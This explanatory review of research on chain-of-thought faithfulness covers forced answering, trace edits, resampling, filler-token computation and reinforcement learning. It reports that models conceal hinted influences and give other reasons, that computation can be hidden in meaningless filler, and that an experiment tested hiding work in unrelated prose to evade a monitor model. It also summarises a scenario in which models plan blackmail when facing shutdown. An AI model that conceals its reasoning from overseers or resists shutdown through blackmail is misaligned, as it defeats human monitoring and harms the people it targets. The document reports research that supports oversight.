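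| Text before the check | The check | Model that uses the check | Model that ignores the check | Model that has 408 ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| **Score** | | **0.31** | **0** | **0** |

Altering the check makes almost no difference to any of the models when the earlier text is intact. Altering the earlier text shows that the first model would have used its check to recover from an error, so the score can distinguish a confirming check from padding.

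On competition mathematics, Zhao and colleagues classed nearly 60% of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B as "decorative", meaning that they scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. In a 7-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7.

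Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace about the side length of an octagon, the model found 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", recalculated with more decimal places and found 4.14 again. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005. In another trace, altering a check of a trigonometric identity changed the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth.

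These shares probably overstate the amount of padding, because Zhao and colleagues made the model answer immediately after each step. A model that needs all its working has near-zero confidence in 408 after the first line, whether that line gives 340 or 350, so the line gets a low score even though the answer depends on it. Later steps scored higher on average, which fits this explanation. The researchers describe the score as an approximation that doesn't fully capture how steps depend on one another.

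They also removed the lowest-scoring steps from traces and had the model answer from what was left. For Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. However, the high-scoring steps tend to come late, where the text may already state the result. A model could copy the answer from them even if it had needed the deleted steps to work it out.

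A training experiment avoids this problem, because the model had to find the answers itself. After training on 300 shortened traces, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model still solved 88% of the mathematics problems, and its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about two thirds of 732, so the reduction was one third.) At least some of the steps were therefore unnecessary, although the retrained model may have learned to do part of the computation in its activations.

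Zhao and colleagues could also make a model use a step it had ignored. They took the average difference between a model's activations on high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, then added it to the activations on a chosen step. When a model had written a correct check but still answered wrongly, this recovered the right answer up to 51% of the time. A check can thus contain useful information that the model doesn't use, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether the model used it.

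### When models notice the error

Experimenters have to let models continue an altered trace to see whether they repair it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open reasoning models, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved.

They edited each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and removed everything after the edit. Some edits were harmless, such as a correct step by another model or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far. Others added noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The rest were misleading, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated trace. The model then wrote eight continuations, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five reached the right answer.

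Most models recovered from the edits almost every time, though the smallest did worse and early edits did more harm than late ones. Two of the larger models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them. The models often commented on the edit. After a passage about the American Civil War appeared in a problem about two-digit numbers, one wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War," and went back to the problem.

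An unchanged answer in these experiments doesn't mean the model ignored the text. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply after most of the edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

To test whether the doubt itself helped, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. Adding it raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was the start of an unrelated trace, placed 10% of the way through. The gain was less than one point when the edit was a wrong step, perhaps because there was little left to improve.

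Recovery from errors made traces longer. This table gives the change in length for eight of the nine models, leaving out the inserted text:

| Edit | Change in trace length |
|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 0% to +14% |
| Wrong step | +9% to +32% |
| False mathematical fact | +11% to +66% |
| Random characters | +6% to +111% |
| Start of an unrelated trace | +21% to +146% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +53% to +665% |

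The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces about four to seven times as long after every kind of edit. Even a correct step had this effect, so most of the model's extra text probably wasn't a response to errors. For the other models, the pattern suggests that some of the length came from recovering from errors.

The experiment is less informative about whether the models needed the text they had written before the edit. They could usually solve these problems from scratch, so they may have recovered by starting again from the question. Von Recum and colleagues found some support for this in a further test, in which they edited a trace 30% of the way through and had a different model finish it. QwQ-32B reached the right answer 97% of the time from the smallest model's traces and 99% from its own. The smallest model reached it 67% of the time from QwQ's traces and 65% from its own.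 Success therefore depended much more on which model finished the trace than on which had started it.

### Changing the wording

If a model uses only the content of its trace, paraphrasing the trace should make no difference. It made almost no difference for the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023, but von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any of their other edits, including the misleading ones.

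They attribute this to the paraphrases' removal of much of the hedging. The mathematics remained, but only 7% of sentences expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Traces became 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models but more than tripled in the other two. The short traces in the 2023 experiment may have contained little hedging to remove.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because paraphrasing rewrote everything up to the chosen point, while each of the other edits changed a single step. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase recovered only 3 percentage points on the logic problems. Still, the result counts against removing hesitation from traces as padding, because some of it seems to affect what the model does next.

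### Hints the model can't check

Models recover well from mathematical errors partly because they can check a false statement against the problem. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used requests with no right answer, such as listing the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of 50 requests, they chose an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein.

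They then inserted a thought into the trace telling the model to leave that item out. The hostile version gave hatred of humans as the reason. The plausible version gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Across 45,000 responses, 15,000 of them without a hint, the chosen item appeared this often:

| Model | No hint | Hostile hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|
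| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The request was identical in every condition, so the inserted text must have caused the change. This rules out the idea that a trace only describes decisions made elsewhere. But the hint was a direct instruction, which is a much stronger influence than most sentences in a trace. The experiment therefore shows that a trace can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary trace does so.

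When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hostile hint 5% of the time and Qwen3-235B 18%. They mentioned the plausible hint more often, 35% and 71% of the time respectively. These rates may be too low, because the researchers seem to have asked after every hinted response, including those that did list the item. In the paper's examples, the models gave other reasons, such as representing a range of fields.

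### Removing one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, examined how sentences within a trace depend on one another. They removed one sentence, kept the others up to a later target sentence, and had the model write the target again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the result. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original target, they concluded that the target depended on the removed sentence.

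They then tested whether people could see these dependencies. Eighty readers with university degrees answered 50 questions about traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school mathematics problems. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when removed. Readers picked the right sentence 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Even on questions where many readers agreed, the most popular choice was usually wrong.

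One of the questions helps explain the low score. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, which a reader might well choose, didn't change the target, presumably because the model could still find the number in the problem. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change it, and the model moved on to planning its next step.

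The readers were looking for the source of the information, while the experiment measured what determined the next sentence. A model can write a different next sentence and still reach the same answer. The low score shows that people can't identify the influential sentences by reading a trace, but it doesn't mean they misunderstand the mathematics. They may dismiss a sentence as padding when it determines where the reasoning goes next, or think a redundant sentence matters because it states a key number.

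### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of a sentence on the final answer without inserting any foreign text. They had the model complete the trace 100 times from just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a new sentence in that place. To make sure they had really removed the original idea, they kept only the replacements that differed in meaning. The importance of a sentence *S* is then

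$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid S\text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S\text{ kept})\,\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Resampling and forced answering gave different results on the same traces. Calculations mattered most under forced answering, but under resampling the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including decisions to go back and reconsider.

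One of their problems shows how both can be right. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially worked toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. A sentence proposing to check the leading digit calculates nothing, so forcing an answer right after it might still give 20, and forced answering therefore attributes the correction to the later arithmetic. But once the model has decided to check, it will probably do the arithmetic correctly in nearly every continuation, so resampling attributes the correction to the decision.

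This supports the concern that the True-Thinking Score underrates steps that set up later work, but the evidence is limited because it comes mainly from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model. Bogdan and colleagues chose 10 problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a change of plan could most affect the result. They also left out the text after the model had settled on an answer, where much of the padding is likely to be.

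As a further check, they blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time, so that later tokens couldn't use it directly, and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

### Edits the model wouldn't write

An inserted sentence may have little effect simply because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that a company plans to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond by planning blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand, took some from other traces, and got others by resampling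 at the insertion point until the model produced one with the right meaning.

Handwritten and borrowed sentences had effects close to zero on average. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model carried on as before after only 11% of the resampled insertions, compared with about a quarter of the handwritten or borrowed ones. The rates at which it immediately changed its plan differed much less, at 67% for resampled sentences and 62% to 65% for the others. Still, a null result from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that a model ignores its trace.

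Deletion has a similar problem, because a model may write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped coming back, and counted the attempts. They measured a sentence's importance using only the continuations in which its content never reappeared.

With a single round of resampling, all types of sentence in the blackmail traces seemed about equally important. Once the researchers excluded resamples that repeated the removed idea, sentences that made a plan stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the rate of blackmail. Unlike a single deletion, repeated resampling thus distinguished ideas the model could do without from ideas so important that it kept returning to them.

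Macar and colleagues used another design to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the question. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, so the hint could influence the new answer only through those sentences.

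Transplanting more of the trace made the model give the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. Any trace that argues for a wrong answer might have this effect, so the increase doesn't measure the hint's influence. But it does show that the text helped produce the answer, even though the text didn't mention the hint that had biased it. The hint also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint.

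## Meaningless tokens that still help: hidden computation over filler

A passage of reasoning may help even if altering it leaves the answer unchanged, because the model may be using its token positions for computation rather than its words. To study this, researchers have a model answer without reasoning but put filler, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Recent large models often do better with this filler than when they answer immediately. There is much less evidence on whether the long traces that grow under reinforcement learning help in the same way.

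### What happens at a dot

A transformer runs every token through all of its layers, including a filler token such as a dot. At each layer, attention lets the dot's position use what the layers below computed at earlier positions, including those of the question. Later positions can then use the results computed at the dot's position, which can be unrelated to the dot itself.

In the 17 × 24 example, the layers at one dot might compute 17 × 20 = 340 while the layers at another compute 17 × 4 = 68. A few layers higher, the position that produces the answer can read both numbers and add them. Without the dots, the network would have to do all this at the last few positions of the prompt, which may not have enough capacity.

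Unlike written results, dots don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. Later positions can use a result from layer 20 only in layers 21 and above, so a network with 40 layers can run at most 40 dependent steps in sequence, however many dots there are. This holds even if the model writes the dots itself, because a dot is the same token whatever the network has computed.

Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, not later ones, so filler should help only if it comes after the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 multiply four-digit numbers without reasoning. It got 71.8% right with no filler, 73.4% with the word "pause" repeated before the question, and 80.7% with the repetitions after it.

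### More width but no more depth

A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits described earlier. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that filler dots add gates to such a circuit but don't change its depth. If the number of dots is polynomial in the length of the input, the circuit's size stays polynomial, so the transformer still can't solve anything outside TC⁰.

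Within TC⁰, dots can help with problems that involve checking many combinations. Pfau and colleagues used a version of the 3SUM problem. The model receives a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and must determine whether any three entries have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in each place. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With dots, the model can add all six pairs at the same layer, one pair per position. At the next layer, each of these positions checks for a third entry that completes its pair.

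Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, later settled an open question by proving that a polynomial number of blank tokens lets a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰. Their proof assigns one blank token to each combination of positions that a condition might refer to, so a condition on three positions in a 20-token input needs 20³ = 8,000 blanks. The transformer evaluates the condition for all these combinations in parallel, and each further layer handles one more level of the condition's nesting.

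The theorem concerns an idealised transformer that attends only to the highest-scoring positions and whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. To get beyond TC⁰, the network would also have to repeat some of its layers more times as inputs got longer.

Theorists expect written steps to let a model solve problems outside TC⁰, so filler probably can't replace them in general. It may still replace some of them, because a task that people do in sequence can have a parallel solution. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but it takes only three if each step adds all the remaining numbers in pairs at the same time.

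### Small models needed demonstrations

The theory shows what a network could do with dots, but not whether it would learn to do so in training. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on 3SUM. On lists of 12 entries, models reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, a score the researchers describe as near random. The models without dots had five times as many passes through the training data.

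The researchers tested whether the dots held useful results by freezing all of a trained model except its last attention layer, then retraining that layer to answer from fewer dots. With 60% of the dots, accuracy was 98%. This fits the pairwise method, because the full set had about two dots per pair.

The models learned to benefit from dots only when they also trained on a particular kind of worked example. Half of the training data had dots, and the other half listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order, so that no sum depended on an earlier one. Models that trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%, no better than without them. When the worked examples instead showed a step-by-step search, with later steps depending on earlier results, the models failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs.

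That makes it less likely that reinforcement learning can easily teach a model to compute over filler. A reward for the final answer doesn't specify what to compute at each dot, and most written reasoning is sequential.

Work on "pause" tokens, which researchers insert to give a model extra passes, similarly suggests that meaningless tokens can help. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that models improved across benchmarks when their pretraining included pause tokens, but that results were mixed when the tokens appeared only in later training.

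### Gains in large models

Early tests of commercial models mostly found no benefit. When Lanham and colleagues replaced reasoning traces with dots in 2023, accuracy was no better than when the model answered immediately, and Pfau and colleagues cite null results for both Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was an exception, gaining about 10 percentage points on a set of grade-school word problems but little or nothing on three other mathematical tasks.

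By December 2025, several models showed clear gains. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats…*, tested 17 models with filler on 907 mostly easy competition problems. Each prompt began with ten examples of problems and bare answers, and the model then had to answer immediately. In one condition, a count from 1 to 300 followed the problem. In another, the problem appeared five times. These are some of the results:

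| Model | Neither | Count to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

The last three models gained nothing that chance couldn't explain. Counting didn't measurably help GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 on these problems either.

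One model, Gemini 3 Pro, did much worse on generated arithmetic expressions when it had to read a count to 100 first, falling from 53.2% to 31.8%. But its score rose to 68.3% when the expression appeared ten times, and counting helped it on the competition problems. The model could evidently use extra positions on arithmetic, so the string of numbers probably interfered with the calculation.

For Opus 4.5, the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain. When the prompt said filler would follow but none did, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as without filler. When the prompt described the count as a distraction, the model still scored 51.1%. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as numbers.

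Repeating the problem also gives the model more positions, and it lets the model use the whole question when processing the first words of the second copy. For the weaker models, repetition was more reliable than counting. Ordinary traces often restate the question, and some of those restatements may help in the same way, though a reader might take them for padding.

Greenblatt warns that the benefit may be limited to arithmetic. The competition problems involve a lot of it, and Opus 4.5 gained twice as much on the generated expressions (46.8% to 58.7%) as on those problems. Even gains on word problems could come from the arithmetic in them. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), however, reports gains on question answering as well as mathematics, which suggests a wider benefit. It also found that smaller models gained more, whereas the weakest models in the table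 gained nothing. The choice of filler may explain some of this difference, since the kind and amount that worked varied between models.

Filler helps much less than real reasoning. With a budget of 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Counting to 300 closed only about an eighth of the gap between that score and its score with neither reasoning nor filler.

### Other ways that empty tokens change accuracy

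Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models, some of them with 17 kinds of filler. The effect varied with the model, the task, the filler and the number of examples in the prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 percentage points on multiplication when it counted to 100, but lost 1.8 on nested arithmetic. With ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplications right without filler and almost none after a list of animal names. The names led it to abandon the short answer format and write at length, so the drop is weak evidence of how well it can multiply.

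The paper's largest gain is also its least reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its responses to the filler prompt. The researchers discarded those responses, and the remaining ones probably came from easier problems.

A more basic difficulty is that filler can help even when its positions have no access to the question. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B on multiplication, with no examples in the prompt, counting as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the filler positions were blocked from attending to anything before them, including the question. Those positions couldn't have done any work on the question, so the tokens must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing where the model directed its attention when it answered.

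A gain from filler is therefore not enough to establish hidden computation. That takes evidence from inside the network.

### Finding the hidden values

Brauer and colleagues looked for such evidence in DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, using problems with definite intermediate values. In one task, a system of equations, the model might be told that *bec* is 50 and *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, then asked for twice *cad* minus 29. It has to compute 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129. Because the variables are invented and the numbers random, it can't recall these values from training.

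Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%. The benefit was smaller on sums of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon, where accuracy rose from 21% to 24%.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what information the activations at the dots contained. This method applies the network's final output step to activations from an earlier layer and shows which token they would make most likely. For the sums of atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two atomic numbers still appeared but the total was usually missing, so the model had recalled the facts without adding them.

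Like any probe, the lens may pick up information that the network doesn't use. The researchers therefore edited the model's cache, which stores what each position makes available to later ones. They took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different hidden values, and copied only the cache entries for the dots from one problem to the other.

Over 409 pairs, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for the second problem. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, but became the first problem's answer in only 6%. That low rate is unsurprising because the model could still read the original question. The shift in rank is good evidence that the dots held values that affected the answer.

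In a similar experiment on atomic numbers, the lens found the first number at 12 of the 53 filler dots. Copying those 12 positions alone produced 93% of the shift in rank that came from copying all 53.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover hidden values without knowing them in advance. A program listed the 50 tokens that the activations over the filler pointed to most strongly, compared with other problems. A Claude model then guessed from the list what the tested model had computed, without seeing the question or the answer. On problems that the tested model had solved, the hidden values were among the first two guesses 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the task and model.

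Claude's help mattered more on some tasks than on others. Without it, the hidden values were the top two tokens of the relevant type in only 35% to 85% of cases. For DeepSeek V3's sums of atomic numbers, Claude's success rate fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed the words from the list, because it had been using the names of elements as clues. The equations contained no such clues, and the hidden value was among the top two numbers 82% of the time without Claude. All the values were single numbers or names, which are much easier to find than a plan or a comparison of several options.

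### How filler differs from written working

Unlike DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning. With its reasoning suppressed, supplied filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. Filler that it wrote itself also helped, raising accuracy from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25.

The model wrote dots only after the researchers instructed it not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, and even then it followed the format in only 71% of attempts. The researchers scored only those attempts, which could have favoured easier problems. But the gain was about as large when the researchers supplied the filler themselves, so this selection probably doesn't explain the gain.

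They also compared how DeepSeek V3 solved 500 equation problems with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value formed just before the model wrote it.

In this task, written reasoning didn't seem to work like filler, because the later values would then have appeared in the activations long before the text reached them. The comparison is visual, though, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that written reasoning and filler use different algorithms. They also arranged the examples so that the written steps always came at the same places, unlike the steps in a long trace that returns to earlier work.

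*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports the same distinction. It removed everything except numbers and symbols from traces for arithmetic and similar tasks, and this had little effect on accuracy. If the models had been using the surrounding words as room for computation, removing them should have lowered accuracy more. Accuracy seems to have depended mostly on the intermediate results.

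### Traces from the wrong problem

Dots are an extreme case, since nobody would mistake them for reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied text that looks like reasoning but has no connection to the problem. They trained small transformers on mazes, in the same setting as the earlier experiment on trace length. One group of models learned only from the correct paths, a second also saw the steps of the A\* search algorithm, and a third saw A\* steps from a different maze.

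On new mazes of the same type, the model trained only on paths solved 10.0%, the model trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and the model trained with mismatched traces solved 83.3%. The traces helped a great deal, even when they described a different maze.

The mismatched traces may have served as filler, giving the network room to find the path in its activations, but there are other explanations. Learning to predict A\* steps could have taught the network something useful about grids in general, even when the steps came from another maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that intermediate tokens may act as an addition to the prompt that brings a problem closer to what the model saw in training. Training another model with equally long rows of dots would help distinguish these explanations.

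The team then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding solutions and not the traces. A program checked whether each trace was a valid run of A\* on the maze in question. The first two rows below are for mazes without loops, and the last two are for cave-like mazes with open areas:

| Mazes and original traces | Solved before | Valid traces before | Solved after | Valid traces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
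| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, mismatched traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like, mismatched traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The percentages for valid traces cover only solved mazes. In the second and fourth rows, reinforcement learning made the model better at solving mazes, but its traces still described the wrong mazes. Rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to correct its trace if the answer doesn't depend on the trace's content.

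In the third row, most traces were valid at first, but the share of valid traces fell as accuracy rose. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that training separated the answer from the text, but it is weaker than it looks because a single wrong step makes the whole trace invalid. If a trace had 500 steps and each was right 99.9% of the time, only about 61% of traces would be valid. A small rise in errors per step can therefore cause a large fall in the share of valid traces, and the model may still have been using most of its working. In the first row, validity didn't fall.

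The maze models also started out very differently from a large language model. The mismatched ones learned from the start that traces are unrelated to the problem, while a large language model has read a vast amount of text in which the working is related to the answer.

### Does reinforcement learning turn traces into filler?

Large models could use filler before anyone trained them to write long reasoning. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both benefited from it, and *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* traced the ability to pretraining by testing models at intermediate stages. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have changed this ability much in Kimi K2.5. On sums of atomic numbers, filler raised accuracy from 27% to about 35% in Kimi K2 and from 39% to 48% in Kimi K2.5, and the hidden values appeared in much the same pattern in both models.

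Outcome-based training could in principle lead models to use this ability more, because it gives every token of a successful response the same credit, including tokens that helped only through their positions. But written reasoning usually helps more. If each round of training copies only correct responses, as in the earlier example, the odds between two methods change by the ratio of their success rates. With Opus 4.5's results on the competition problems, the odds of counting over answering immediately would grow by a factor of 51.0/45.2, or about 1.13, per round. The odds of written reasoning over counting would grow by a factor of 90.6/51.0, or about 1.78.

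A reward for correct answers should therefore favour written reasoning wherever a model can produce it. Filler could still become more common, because filler in the same trace as that reasoning would get the same credit.

Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen Qwen3-235B's use of filler by training it with reinforcement learning on multiplication and nested arithmetic. The prompts included examples with randomly chosen kinds of filler. On multiplication, the model soon settled on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet. But compared with answering directly, filler raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right by only about one percentage point, and no benefit persisted at test time. Training the model to imitate examples with filler also failed.

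This is the most direct evidence on whether training creates useful filler, and it suggests that training does not. But it comes from a single model that had benefited from filler only in a narrow range of settings, and the model had no opportunity to write ordinary reasoning. A longer run or a stronger model might give a different result.

The same researchers also tested whether the model would hide work on one question in ordinary prose about another. They gave it two grade-school mathematics questions at once and rewarded it for answering the second correctly while keeping the second trace short relative to the first. Another model discouraged it from discussing the second question in the first trace. The model wrote at length about the first question, which made the second trace relatively short. Removing the second trace reduced accuracy on the second question but removing the first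 did not, so the extra text was padding for that question.

Traces can also stop making sense to a reader without becoming filler. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and that this state need not match what the words mean in English. If so, the choice of each token would carry a result back to the network's first layer, which dots can't do. Replacing the text with a paraphrase or a row of dots would destroy that information.

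*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* describes a small example of hidden computation, in which models stored each intermediate number in a single token with no readable value. These models did better at multiplying five-digit numbers than models with ordinary traces.

Researchers could test whether training turns ordinary traces into filler by repeating the earlier comparison between deleting passages and replacing them with dots, using models from several stages of a training run. If the passages were becoming filler, dots would preserve more and more of the accuracy that is lost when they are deleted. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a model may need examples before it can use dots at all. None of the experiments above tracked ordinary traces this way, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning changes a model's hidden computation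 when the model is free to reason in words.

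## Whether reinforcement learning makes answers depend more on their traces

Most of the experiments so far tested finished models. Researchers can also run the same test before and after reinforcement learning to see whether training makes a model's answers depend more on its traces. Training increased this dependence in some cases and reduced it in others. Which happened seems to depend largely on whether the model could solve the task without writing anything.

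### A score for causal importance

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned forced answering into a single number. They cut a trace of $T$ tokens after every token and recorded $p_k$, the probability that the model, answering at once after $k$ tokens, gives the same answer as after the full trace. The causal importance of the trace is

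$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two probabilities from their midpoint. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Suppose an experimenter cuts a trace at ten points, and the probability of the final answer jumps from 0.25, a blind guess among four options, to 0.95. The divergence between 0.25 and 0.95 is about 0.29, so each prefix before the jump contributes 0.29 and each one after it contributes nothing:

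| Trace | Prefixes before the jump | Total prefixes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump | 2 | 10 | 0.06 |
| Late jump | 9 | 10 | 0.26 |
| Late jump, then ten prefixes of restatement | 9 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Ten prefixes of padding, then the late-jump trace | 19 | 20 | 0.28 |

Restating the result at the end halves the causal importance score, although the answer depends on the working just as much as before. Padding before the jump raises the score slightly. If the score falls during training, the model may be relying less on its working, or it may only be writing longer endings.

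Yu and colleagues also scored sufficiency, which is whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. They deleted the answer from the trace and had another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, draw a conclusion from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two conclusions match and 0 if they don't. Because GPT-4o-mini can fill in missing steps, an incomplete trace can still score 1. The test also favours traces that restate the question, since a trace that doesn't state the numbers it uses may be impossible to follow without the question.

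### Forty kinds of puzzle

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, with GRPO on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores.

Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a geometry task, for example, the trained model wrote out the equations of lines and calculated where they crossed. On a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to general plans that showed no intermediate matrices.

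A model's causal importance can be near zero because it had settled on its answer before it started writing, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret such a score. A model that is still guessing at the end would also score near zero, because the probability of its answer stays low throughout. In both cases the trace contributed little.

The 50-point threshold is not a general rule. When the researchers trained on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Sufficiency also generally rose on the puzzles when they trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The declines may therefore reflect small models and puzzles with shortcuts more than outcome-based training in general.

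### Training without any trace

If a model doesn't use its trace, it should learn just as well without one. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately.

On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces finished about 5 points less accurate, on average, than the models that didn't. They finished about 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one score had ended high.

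This is stronger evidence of padding than a low score alone. Training without a trace removes the token positions as well as the words, yet the models that answered immediately did no worse, so the unused traces can't have been useful as filler either.

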